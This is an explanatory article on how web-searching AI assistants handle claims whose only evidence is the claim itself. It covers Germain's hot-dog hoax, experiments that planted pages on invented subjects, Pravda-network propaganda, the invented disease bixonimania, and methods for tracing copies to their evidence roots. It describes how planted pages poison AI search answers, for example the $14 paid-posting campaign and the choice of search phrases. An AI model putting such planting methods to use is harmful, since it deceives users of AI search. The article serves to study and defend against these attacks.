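# Fact-checking with AI when the disputed claim dominates the retrieved evidence

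## When the only evidence for a claim is the claim itself

Fact-checking with an AI assistant means giving a chatbot such as ChatGPT a statement, document or image and asking whether it is true or genuine. Most assistants can search the web, and for a well-known subject they find many independent sources. Fact-checking becomes unreliable when the search returns only the disputed item or pages that repeat it, because the assistant then has a lot of text but hardly any evidence. It can endorse a false claim, or reject a true one for lack of other sources, even though many true things have only one page about them.

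In February 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain showed how easily one person can create this situation. On a tip from search engine optimization specialist Lily Ray, he published an article on his personal website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and ranked himself first. He claimed to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that does not exist. He recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were presenting the ranking as fact. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's Gemini repeated his text almost word for word, both in its own app and in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, did not repeat the story.

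Gizmodo allows two explanations for this, that Claude was more discerning or that it was slower to pick up the page. The difference matters when judging an assistant, because if a model never retrieved the page, we can't tell how it would have handled it. The other two assistants' later behavior is hard to interpret for a similar reason. When Gizmodo's reporter tried again, ChatGPT, after some prodding, traced the story to "a single misleading or humorous source". That is a good answer, but Germain's BBC article and various follow-ups were already online, so ChatGPT could have reached it by retrieving coverage that exposed the story, without weighing the original page at all.

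Germain also invented a ranking of traffic cops by their skill at Hula-Hooping. Kendra Pierre-Louis, who interviewed him for Scientific American, typed the subject into Google during the recording, and the AI Overview described a nonexistent Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who used hoops to direct traffic.

In both cases a search for the statement found it. But Germain's article would have been online, with the same wording, whether or not the hot dog contest in South Dakota had taken place, so finding it is almost no evidence that the contest happened. A results list from the organizers, a report in a local newspaper, or another contestant's photographs might have been better evidence. An assistant that searched for those would have found nothing, and because the contest was billed as international, their absence would have been some evidence that it never took place.

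### How a web-searching assistant arrives at an answer

A web-searching assistant is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) connected to a search engine. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model answers from documents that a search step adds to its input. A single false page can get through every step that the companies that make these assistants describe in their help pages.

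The model first decides whether to search at all. Anthropic's developer guide, *Web search tool*, explains that Claude searches for recent events, current prices and facts about people or organizations that may have changed. It answers directly when the request draws on settled knowledge or asks for an analysis of content already in the conversation. When a user pastes in a suspicious press release and asks whether it is true, a model that treats this as a request for analysis may never look for other evidence. A developer can change the default with standing instructions, and a user can ask for a search outright.

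If the model does search, it rewrites the question as queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a biotech researcher asking for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reviewing the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025". The researcher never mentioned CHS-114, so the name presumably came from the first batch of pages. Google's advice to website owners describes a related technique called query fan-out, in which the model issues several queries at once. For a question about a weedy lawn, it also searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. This is sensible for most questions, but it carries a risk when a claim is disputed, because the second round of queries can take its terms from the artifact. A follow-up search for "South Dakota Hot Dog International"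 could only lead back to Germain or to people who had read him.

The search engine then retrieves and ranks pages. Google states that its AI features use the same core ranking systems as ordinary search, and OpenAI states that ChatGPT ranks results by several factors meant to favor relevant and reliable material. But ranking works by comparing pages, so it offers little protection when there are no others to compare. Google's search-trend data showed no interest in hot-dog-eating tech journalists, and nobody had been writing about them either, so one page could be the only source on the subject.

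Next, the model reads the search results. Anthropic's basic tool puts every result into the model's input. In newer versions, Claude first writes a short program to keep only the relevant parts. This saves computation but does not obviously help here, because a page that repeats a claim is highly relevant to it. Each result includes a web address, a title, the date of the last update and the content, but no field for where the page's author got the information, so the model has to work out from the text whether two pages share an origin.

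Finally, the model writes its answer and attaches citations. In Anthropic's worked example, a sentence giving mathematician Claude Shannon's birth date has a link to Wikipedia and the passage that supports it. Such a citation shows where the sentence came from. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and tells users to open the source and check that it supports the answer. That check is worth doing, but Germain's article would have passed it because the article fully supported the answer.

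A page of links gave the reader some clues that a written answer leaves out. Germain's own example is that a visitor who lands on his website and reads that he is the champion may reflect that he is perhaps biased. The poverty of the results was visible too. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, searched for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people, and got a first page made up mostly of entries that weather, property and directory services generate automatically for every town in the country. Anyone looking at that list could tell that not much was known. An assistant can turn the same list into a paragraph that reads just like its paragraph on Chicago. (Readers of links were not especially careful either: on Bing at the time, fewer than 3% of queries led anyone to the second page of results.)

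### Copies and evidence roots

Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* advises users to check important information in more than one place. This is good advice if the people behind the other sources can know whether the information is true without relying on the first source.

The *artifact* is the web page, document, screenshot, image, video or recording whose truth or authenticity is in question. A *copy* is any page that repeats the artifact's content without checking it, whether word for word, paraphrased, translated or summarized. A blog post that pastes in what ChatGPT wrote about the hot dog contest is a copy. An *evidence root* is the original observation, reporting or measurement from which a source's support for a claim derives. If the contest had taken place, the judge's count of the hot dogs would have been one root and a spectator's video of the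 table another. *Independent corroboration* is support from at least two separate evidence roots. Any number of pages can share a single root, and presenting them as separate support is false corroboration.

A search engine may not distinguish a page that repeats a claim to deny it from one that copies the claim. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take Germain's title by publishing an article saying she had won a later contest in Paris, but the assistant kept naming Germain (he could not remember whether it was Google's or ChatGPT). He guesses that his BBC article and a few blog posts had given his claim more weight in search. If he is right, the BBC article helped keep the claim prominent even though it told readers the claim was false.

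People mistook copies of a claim for independent evidence long before chatbots existed. This error is usually called circular reporting, in which one piece of information reaches the reader by several routes and so seems to have several sources. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a seventeen-year-old from New York, edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. He had made the name up as a private joke. Hundreds of websites repeated it, then several British newspapers, then books from two university presses. A Wikipedia editor later added a citation for the name, using a newspaper article that had repeated the claim without checking it. Eric Randall exposed the joke in The New Yorker in 2014. If a reader had checked the name in five respectable places during those six years, all five would have traced back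 to Breves's edit.

The remaining term, *data void*, describes the conditions under which one artifact can take over a search. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's Bing, coined it in 2018. Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* recounts that he and danah boyd had noticed people building up material around novel search terms. These people wanted to surround each term with content so that anyone who looked it up would keep going, rather than to gain fame or traffic for a single site. Golebiewski and boyd use the name for search terms on which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic", which includes an image search for "CEO" that returns dozens of white men. A narrower definition is more useful for fact-checking: a data void is a search subject on which little or no reliable material exists, so that whatever anyone publishes on it ranks high. Golebiewski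 and boyd also argue that search companies can't solve the problem by deleting bad pages, because new ones fill the same gap, so somebody has to write good ones. An assistant in the middle of a conversation can't wait for that and has to recognize that it is dealing with a data void.

### Four ways to end up with one source

Suppose an assistant looks up a claim and finds one detailed page and five shorter ones that agree with it. These pages could have come about in quite different ways, and the right answer depends on which one happened.

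A claim may have no independent evidence because the event is only a few hours old. Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs, Texas, before November 2017, when a gunman opened fire in a Baptist church there. Golebiewski and boyd describe how manipulators on Twitter and Reddit immediately tried to tie the town, and then the gunman's name, to the left-wing label "Antifa", knowing that search engines had little else to show. Within hours, Newsweek had run a headline attributing the Antifa story to far-right media, but the search results page cut off the headline before the attribution. Vice and the fact-checking site Snopes later published rebuttals. An assistant asked about the motive that evening should have reported what officials had confirmed, said that the rest was unverified, and suggested asking again the next day, because better evidence usually emerges as breaking news develops.

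An obscure claim made in good faith may never get independent support. Someone who asks when Harrold-Oklaunion rebuilt its school might find one local page with the date and a few directories that copied it. The date is probably right, since no one has a motive to invent it and the page's author was presumably in a position to know. Calling the date suspicious because it has only one source would be over-doubt, the error of rejecting a claim that the evidence supports. The assistant should give the date and attribute it to the local page.

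Some of the content an assistant retrieves has been planted. Besides his own hoax, Germain found AI answers that repeated a cannabis gummy brand's claim to be "free from side effects", and results on hair transplant clinics and gold retirement accounts that came from promotional press releases. Google now counts attempts to manipulate its AI responses as spam. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates that clarification to May 15, 2026, and notes that it added no new rules. People who plant content may also choose the phrase that others search for. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015, wrote that his radicalization began when he typed "black on white crime" into Google. According to Golebiewski and boyd, only white supremacists were building websites around that phrase, so searching for it led to their sites.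 Planted content can be true, but the assistant should say whose interest the page serves and not count the page or its copies as confirmation.

Synthetic media makes the same result harder to interpret. Anyone with an image or video generator can produce footage of an event that never happened, and other accounts will repost it. A false video passes for an observation, which is what an evidence root consists of, while a false article only asserts something. The reposts all agree because they show the same frames. A real accident filmed by a lone bystander produces the same pattern, so the absence of a second recording does not make the first one a fake. The assistant has to treat whether the file is authentic and whether the event occurred as separate questions.

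The retrieved pages can look alike in all of these cases, so an assistant cannot judge the claim from them alone, and the order in which it works matters. It has to begin by recognizing that everything it has found may trace back to the artifact. Otherwise it will stop too soon, because Anthropic puts the usual number of searches for a single-fact question at one to three. Next, it counts evidence roots rather than pages. If there is only one root or none, it searches for what else would exist if the claim were true, using words that the artifact did not supply. If the artifact is an image or a recording, it also examines the file and looks for earlier appearances of it. It reports only after taking these steps. On the day after Germain published, a fair report would have been that the only source for the contest was an article by its declared winner, and that a search for the event, its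 organizers and the other contestants had found no record of it.

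## How planted pages reach an assistant's answers

Germain's hot dog article was one page on one subject, so it doesn't show how often a planted page gets into an answer, or how often the assistant then warns the reader. In 2026, two research teams measured this by inventing subjects and publishing pages about them. The headline rates they reported are high, but those rates include answers that many readers would find acceptable. Researchers who tested assistants on real propaganda found them more resistant.

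### One page for each of 56 invented subjects

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, made up 56 subjects that had little or no coverage on the web, such as the claims that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red and that governments use 5G towers to push people into rural areas. The team, at New York University Abu Dhabi, published one page about each subject and included a few invented names and phrases so that they could recognize the page's content in an answer. They put 20 pages on a long-established website, 21 on new sites that they reported to Google, and 15 on new sites that nobody reported.

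Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each of the 56 subjects in three tones (neutral, excited and skeptical), which gave 504 answers. They counted the planted page as successful if the answer cited it, used its content without citing it, or merely listed it among the sources.

The planted page appeared in 156 answers, or 31%. It never appeared when the hosting site had low visibility. For the 41 pages on sites with medium or high visibility, the rate was 42.3%.

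Before any of the pages went online, the team put 23 of the neutral questions to ChatGPT. It denied that 17 of the subjects existed and related the other six to something real, although three of those six answers also contained unsupported claims. ChatGPT usually did well when it found nothing about a subject, but its answers became less reliable once it could find one page.

### What the 31% includes

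Of the 156 answers, seven only listed the page. The other 149 cited it or used its content, and 40 of those (26.8%) included some warning, such as that no official source confirmed the claim. The remaining 109 answers, about 22% of all 504, repeated the page's content without any warning. Without the low-visibility pages, the share is 109 of 369, or about 30%. These figures are more useful than the 31% for judging an assistant, because an answer that cites a lone page and warns that nothing else supports it is a good answer.

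Even the 22% can include answers that are mostly true, because some of the pages only gave a new name to something real. One page called informed consent, the procedure by which a patient agrees to treatment, the "Procedural Risk Acknowledgment Protocol", and six of the nine answers on that subject cited the page. An answer that explains the phrase as a form of informed consent is mostly true, although nobody uses the term. Another page presented green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi as coordinated political branding, and all nine answers cited it. Repeating that story is a much worse error, but the scoring treats the two alike.

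Claude's silence about the hot dog contest raised the larger difficulty. When an answer omitted the planted page, Guerra and colleagues do not show whether the model had retrieved it. We would most like to know how often models passed on the planted content without a warning when they had retrieved the page. If we assume that the searches never found the low-visibility pages, that share could be anywhere from 30%, if the searches found the other pages every time, to 70% (109 of 156), if the searches found those pages only when they showed up in the answer.

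The results for the individual assistants suggest that search explains much of whether a planted page reaches an answer. The page appeared in 56 of Gemini's 168 answers, 50 of ChatGPT's and 50 of Sonar Pro's, and the team found no significant difference between them. But Gemini surfaced the page in 78% of its answers about the long-established site and only 14% of those about the new sites that Google knew of. For ChatGPT, the figures were 38% and 43%. The team's statistical model had no term for this interaction, so their conclusion that the choice of assistant hardly matters holds only on average. Gemini searches with Google, so its results may reflect how Google ranks established sites more than how carefully Gemini reads. Similarly, the zero for low-visibility pages is not evidence that the assistants used good judgment.

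### What a skeptical question changed

The team made questions skeptical by adding phrases such as "I have some doubts about", and excited by saying that the subject sounded intriguing or promising. The counts below combine the answers from all three assistants, for a total of 168 per tone.

| Tone of question | Page appeared | Cited or used, with a warning | Cited or used, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
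| Excited | 57 | 14 | 41 |
| Neutral | 52 | 8 | 42 |
| Skeptical | 47 | 18 | 26 |

Asking skeptical questions barely changed whether the page appeared. The drop from 52 to 47 could easily be chance, and the team's tests rule out an effect of tone large enough to halve or double the odds. This is expected, since doubting a claim does not put new pages on the web. But the assistants added warnings more often when the question was skeptical, in 18 of the 44 answers that cited or used the page, compared with 8 of 50 for neutral questions.

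Guerra and colleagues conclude that skeptical questions help only weakly, but the effect on what reaches users looks larger. Answers that repeated the planted claim without a warning fell from 42 to 26, a drop of more than a third. This drop is only suggestive, because the team tested the claim's appearance and the warnings separately, not in combination. The experiment also included no true claims about obscure subjects, so it could not have detected whether a skeptical question makes an assistant warn about everything with a single source.

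The words in the question may matter more than its tone. When the team rewrote the neutral questions to include two more phrases from each planted page, the page appeared in 65 of 168 answers instead of 52. A user who pastes in a whole press release supplies far more of its vocabulary. The same effect might explain a result in *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), the transcript of an event at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. A speaker there reported that assistants cited more Russian propaganda each time the researchers made their questions more biased. A loaded question about the war in Ukraine probably contains the propagandists' terms, which a phrase like "this sounds intriguing" does not.

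### Ten AI-search platforms

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai studied AI-search citations to websites where members of the public can post. They put 120 questions to ten AI-search platforms, including ChatGPT, Grok, Perplexity and the Chinese assistants Doubao, DeepSeek and Kimi, and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. On average, 8.2 of each platform's ten most-cited domains let ordinary users publish. Readers who see a familiar domain name under an answer can therefore often tell who hosts the page, but not who wrote it or whether anyone checked it.

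The team then published articles about a concept it had made up, and eight of the ten platforms cited them within seven days. From the day a platform first cited the articles, it cited them in 62.9% of its answers on average, and 32.2% of those answers contained an invented detail. These rates exclude the days before a platform's first citation and the two platforms that never cited the articles. Across all ten platforms and the whole week, the citation rate was closer to 40%.

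The result for one invented concept could have been a fluke, so the team repeated the test on ten more subjects, including products, places and food. They collected 2,100 answers, of which 32.4% cited the planted posts and 28.8% contained an invented detail. The planted material for one subject never reached an answer, while the material for another reached answers on eight platforms. The similarity to the 31% in the Abu Dhabi experiment is probably a coincidence, because Liu and colleagues published three posts per subject rather than one and chose sites that the platforms already tended to cite.

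Liu and colleagues measured whether the planted content appeared in an answer, not whether the answer endorsed it. An assistant that repeated an invented detail only to say it had found no confirmation would still count. In contrast, Perplexity cited the articles on the made-up concept in 13 of 35 answers without repeating any invented details.

The team also paid a commercial vendor $14 to promote a fictitious research topic. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had put up 13 posts on five websites, and within another hour Doubao cited one of them and repeated the invented details. All 13 posts were based on the same text from the researchers, so an assistant that counted pages would have found 13 sources for a claim with no evidence behind it. Deleting false pages doesn't immediately fix the answers. After the team removed its articles on the made-up concept, Doubao kept citing them for the remaining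 four days of measurement.

### Assistants resist known propaganda better

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested how AI assistants respond to false claims already in circulation. In April 2025 they put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked the questions repeatedly from Manchester and Bern and collected 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported the false claim.

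Thirty-four answers linked to the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. Four used the link to support a false claim. Another ten said there were conflicting reports, which is still a fault because it presents a fabrication as one side of a genuine dispute.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) tested more recent stories. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, took 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The six chatbots they tested rejected the falsehood about three quarters of the time. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Google's rejected most of the false stories, but Bing's did so less than half the time.

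The 31%, 25% and 5% figures are not enough to conclude that invented subjects are the most dangerous, because each team counted something different. NPR counted an answer as a success only if it corrected the user at the start, analyzed the claim accurately and reached the right conclusion. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. In the sixth paragraph, it added that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count that as a success, but the Abu Dhabi team might have counted it as a warned answer if the caution was close enough to the citation.

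The 22% of answers that passed on planted content without a warning is a fairer figure to compare. NPR's failure rate of about a quarter includes muddled answers like Meta AI's, so the two results may not be far apart. The 5% reported by Alyukov and colleagues is clearly lower, but it came from older models, so model improvements between 2025 and 2026 cannot explain the gap.

Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and unlike normal use. That objection is reasonable and applies to the other experiments too. They show what happens when someone asks about a planted claim, but we still don't know how often people do.

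### Deliberate flooding or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues were responding to NewsGuard, which had reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network a third of the time. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, puts NewsGuard's case. The network has about 150 sites and publishes tens of thousands of articles a week, and Sadeghi argues that its purpose is to get false claims into AI models rather than to reach human readers. This is sometimes called LLM grooming. There is some evidence of intent: at a roundtable in Moscow, the propagandist John Mark Dougan said that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". (NewsGuard sells AI companies data for blocking such claims, so it has a commercial interest in the question.)

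Alyukov and colleagues argue that the cause is mostly a lack of good information. If flooding worked, they reason, links to Pravda should appear in answers to all sorts of questions. But they found none in the 96 answers to broad questions that the press had covered well, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not reported. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as false.

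Their result fits the data-void explanation, but the evidence is limited. The 34 links came from only five questions, and Copilot produced 28 of them. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never linked to Pravda. Those answers might have come from Gemini's training data, from other websites, or from Gemini making things up, and the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

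The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Sadeghi grants that chatbots do well on heavily reported events, such as the massacre in Bucha, and fail where credible coverage is thin. Sadeghi's examples include Jepp Hansen, a nonexistent Danish pilot who Russian state media reported had been killed in a missile strike. Almost nothing else online mentioned that name, and several chatbots repeated the story. The propagandists created both the false claim and the data void, so it makes little sense to blame one rather than the other.

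The experiments with invented subjects show that one page can be enough to get a false claim into an assistant's answer, so flooding the web isn't necessary. Flooding might still do harm by producing copies that look like corroboration, or by getting into the text from which future models learn, but none of these experiments tested either possibility. Blocking the Pravda network's domains would not be enough to keep its stories out of answers. When NewsGuard repeated its audit in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated the same stories from other propaganda sites.

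### Do published rebuttals explain the difference?

Assistants may resist propaganda because someone has already debunked it. A search for a well-known Kremlin claim returns the claim together with several fact-checks, whereas a search for red aircraft at the Singapore Airshow could only return the planted page. If this fully explains the difference, the assistants in the Abu Dhabi experiment were no more gullible than the others but found nothing that contradicted the page.

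*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* provides direct evidence that rebuttals help. It covers 2,268 responses from four models to 63 fabrications by state-sponsored influence operations. Even one published fact-check could shift a model from hedging about a fabrication to rejecting it outright. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, questions chatbots just before it publishes its own articles, so its rebuttal is not yet online. It found multiple errors, including answers that called a fake council poster official and answers that wrongly placed footage in Iran or Israel.

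However, the models that moved to rejection had already been hedging, not expressing belief, before they had a rebuttal. The results for Kremlin-linked claims also suggest that models can be cautious without one. Five of the 13 questions that Alyukov and colleagues asked were about details too obscure for anyone to have debunked, and these produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 answers that supported a falsehood had been among them, the rate would be 13%, well below the 22% for invented subjects. This is probably because the claims resemble famous ones. A model that can identify the story about American bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine as propaganda has a basis for questioning a new version set in Armenia.

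Something similar happened with the invented subjects, none of which had a rebuttal. The page about 5G towers appeared in none of its nine answers, even though it was on the long-established website. The page about green jackets appeared in all nine of its answers. Conspiracy-style questions as a group were the least likely to bring up the planted page. Guerra and colleagues suggest that loaded questions may make the model more cautious, but they could not confirm this.

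Other pages on a subject also help keep a planted claim out of answers, even if they never mention it. Liu and colleagues invented a product as well as a concept, and neither had any rebuttals. Only three platforms cited the product, against eight for the concept, and its invented details appeared in 4.7% of answers after the first citation, compared with 32.2% for the concept. A question about which product to buy brings up real products, and these presumably crowded out the fake one. The figure was lower still, at 3.5%, for articles on an opinion topic that people had already discussed widely. The team warns that it can't single out one cause, because the subject, the competition and the purpose of the question all changed together.

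So published rebuttals are only part of the explanation. Assistants are most exposed when a claim is new, specific and harmless-sounding, because they then have no fact-check, no similar falsehood to compare it with and few other pages on the subject. They can still check where the claim came from, which doesn't require a published fact-check. When NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed an online petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT answered that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data.

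## Counting independent sources and weighing copies

To check where a claim came from, an assistant has to group the pages it found by the original source they rely on. Ten pages in one group usually count for about as much as one page. The grouping can be difficult because people who copy a story seldom say so.

### Grouping pages by evidence root

The assistant should start from one precise claim, since a page can be an original source for one statement and a copy for another. For example, a newspaper might send a reporter to a factory fire but take the cause from the company's press release. Its article is then an evidence root for the fire and a copy for the cause. A page that quotes the claim to deny it doesn't belong in any supporting group.

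For each page, the assistant asks how the author could know that the claim is true. Some authors say they were there, took a measurement or interviewed a witness. Others name another publication, so the assistant opens it and asks the same question, continuing until it reaches someone who observed something or a page that names no source. It has to open each cited document rather than rely on another page's description, because the citations may end in a dead link or lead back to a page it has already counted, as they did with the coati's false name.

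Dates help establish who could have copied whom. An author can't draw on a page that doesn't exist yet, so the earliest page with a new name or number is the best candidate for its origin. The assistant needs the date the page was first published, but search tools often give the date of the last update. An archived copy of the page can establish when it was first published.

When authors name no source, the assistant can compare their texts. Two reporters at the same press conference may well quote the same sentence, but if both cut the quotation at the same two points, one probably took it from the other. A shared mistake is even stronger evidence of copying. People who check a date independently tend to agree on the right one, but they rarely arrive at the same wrong one by chance, because there are many wrong dates.

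If the assistant can't trace where a page got the claim, it should put the page in the artifact's group when the page is newer than the artifact, names no source and adds no new detail. This will sometimes be unfair to an author who did check the claim, but counting a copy as an independent source is usually the worse error.

Someone can also pass off a copied claim as their own observation. The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report* describes a "rare case report" in the journal Medicine about a man whose heart was in his abdomen. The authors claimed to have seen this patient, but they had plagiarized the case, apparently including the X-ray, from a ten-year-old April Fools' joke. An assistant that trusted each page's account of its sources would have counted the report as an independent source.

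### Measuring shared wording

A program can find copied wording without understanding it. It lists every run of, say, three consecutive words in each text, called a shingle, and checks how many shingles two texts share. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of shingles that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in at least one. It ranges from 0, when the texts share no shingles, to 1, when they have exactly the same ones.

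The sentences "Bixonimania affects roughly one in 90,000 people worldwide" and "Bixonimania affects about one in 90,000 people worldwide" each have eight words and therefore six three-word shingles. They share "one in 90,000", "in 90,000 people" and "90,000 people worldwide". The other three shingles in each sentence contain "roughly" or "about", so there are nine different shingles in total, and the similarity is 3/9, or 0.33.

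That is a low score for two nearly identical sentences, but a single changed word matters much less in a longer text. If two 300-word articles differ by one word in the middle, they typically share 295 of 301 shingles, for a similarity of 0.98. Similarity can also be low when one text is much longer than the other. A 1,000-word article that includes a 100-word press release in full has a similarity of only about 0.1 to the release. To catch such copying, a developer can also measure what fraction of the shorter text's shingles appear in the longer one.

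Neither measure detects rewording. "About one person in every 90,000 has the condition" makes the same claim as the two sentences above but shares no three-word shingle with them. A French translation would share none either. So while a high score is good evidence of shared text, a low score is not evidence of independence, especially now that anyone can have a chatbot rewrite an article a dozen times.

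Developers can compare meanings instead. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This catches many paraphrases and translations, but it also matches independent eyewitness accounts of the same fire. The comparison can show that two pages make the same claim, but not that one author copied the other. To detect copying, the assistant has to look at details that survive rewording, such as an unusual number, a misspelled name or a factual mistake.

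### Tracing an invented disease

Bixonimania is a disease that doesn't exist. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented it with her team in early 2024 to show how false information gets into language models. Nature published the story in April 2026.

According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team put two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post studies before peer review. The earliest post, from March 16, asked how many people suffer from bixonimania. The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on April 26 and described a condition that turns the eyelids pink, affects about 1 in 90,000 people and can be detected from photographs with 92% accuracy. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024),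 appeared on May 6 and described a randomized trial in which four weeks of blue light darkened the skin around people's eyes.

Chatbots were already repeating the story in April. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fit. Perplexity said one person in 90,000 had it, according to NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition*. In November, the journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. The study described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition.

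By the end of 2024, someone looking into bixonimania could have found two blog posts, two scientific papers, a peer-reviewed article and answers from four chatbots, all traceable to the same team.

The Cureus article is the easiest to trace, because its sentence about bixonimania cites the May preprint. The authors examined real patients and sorted them into four types of dark circles, none of them bixonimania. They recorded skin colors from bluish gray to brownish black, but no pink, and found that patients with more severe dark circles spent more time looking at screens. This is evidence only about ordinary dark circles, though an assistant might mistake it for corroboration.

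The chatbots' April answers can't have come from the May preprint, so they must have drawn on the blog posts or the April preprint. Perplexity's figure of one in 90,000 matches the April preprint's abstract. The team might also have used that figure in a blog post, but the team made it up, so nobody could have arrived at it independently by counting patients.

The May preprint does not cite the April one, so an assistant that only followed references would have treated them as independent. But they share three authors and some mistakes. Both describe blue light as having wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometers, which runs from green to red, and both contain an ungrammatical sentence that begins "This works is a part of". The April preprint also cites a "Bixonimania Research Foundation", with a link to the Medium account that carried the blog posts.

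All of these sources therefore come from a single origin, which was not based on any observations. Readers could have learned this without tracing references, because the team had filled both preprints with warnings.

| Part of the paper | April preprint | May preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Title | No warning | "an RCT with an r-BS design" |
| Methods | A dataset of "fictional individuals" | "Fifty made-up individuals" |
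| Results | "this entire paper is made up" | Skin types Q to Z, on a scale that really runs from I to VI |
| Conclusions | A diagnostic challenge because of the disease's "fictional nature" | No warning |
| Funding | The Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery" | The same foundation, with a grant number ending in 666 |
| Acknowledgments | Ross Geller from the sitcom *Friends*, and a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise | Two characters from the sitcom *Silicon Valley* |
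| References | One entry marked "Fictional Reference" | Two papers dated 2023 with "bixonimania" in the title, before the team had published the word |

The names also contained clues. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "the Lying Loser" and that his university and its city don't exist. She chose the ending "-mania" because it is a psychiatric term that no doctor would use for an eye condition.

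Most of the warnings, however, are in the body of the papers. The April preprint's abstract contains no statement that the disease is fictional, so an assistant that read only the abstract could easily have thought it was real. When a claim depends on one document, the assistant should read all of it.

Official corrections came much later. Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, reports that Cureus acted after Nature contacted it. The journal's notice, *Retraction* (2026), dated March 30, attributes the retraction to three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the decision. The preprint server's notice, *Withdrawn*, shows that the server took down the May preprint on April 10, 2026, almost two years after posting it. An assistant that checked for a retraction during that time would have found none. Even in March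 2026, ChatGPT described the disease in response to Nature as probably made up, then described it as real a few days later.

Osmanovic Thunström believes that the Cureus citation made chatbots more confident that the disease existed. This is her impression, not a measured effect, but the citation did make the evidence look stronger to anyone who counted pages.

The articles that exposed the hoax are not independent of each other either. Smithsonian magazine says the preprints mention funding from "Lord of the Rings" and thank colleagues at the "Starship Enterprise", but the preprints' wording is "University of Fellowship of the Ring" and "USS Enterprise". Osmanovic Thunström used the looser versions in her Scientific American interview, which Smithsonian credits. Much of the coverage thus rests on what one person said. Her account is still strong evidence, because she was in a position to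 know and anyone can confirm it by reading the preprints. One good original source can be enough, so an assistant shouldn't demand two for every claim.

### What miscounting does to the odds

Probability theory shows how much the counting matters. Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, an assistant gives a claim a 10% chance of being true. That is odds of 1 to 9. To update the odds, we multiply them by the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

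new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If the odds that a claim is true start at 1 to 9, and a report is four times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 4 to 9. That is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%, so the claim is more plausible than before but still probably false.

Suppose the assistant finds the same report on five pages. If it treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds by four for each page, which raises them to 1,024 to 9, a probability of 99%. But if four of the pages are copies whose authors would have posted them whether or not the claim was true, each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 31%.

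The first miscounted copy distorts the estimate most. Counting two sources instead of one raises the probability that the claim is true from 31% to 64%, which changes the verdict from "probably false" to "probably true". Counting a third source raises it to 88%, and a fourth to 97%.

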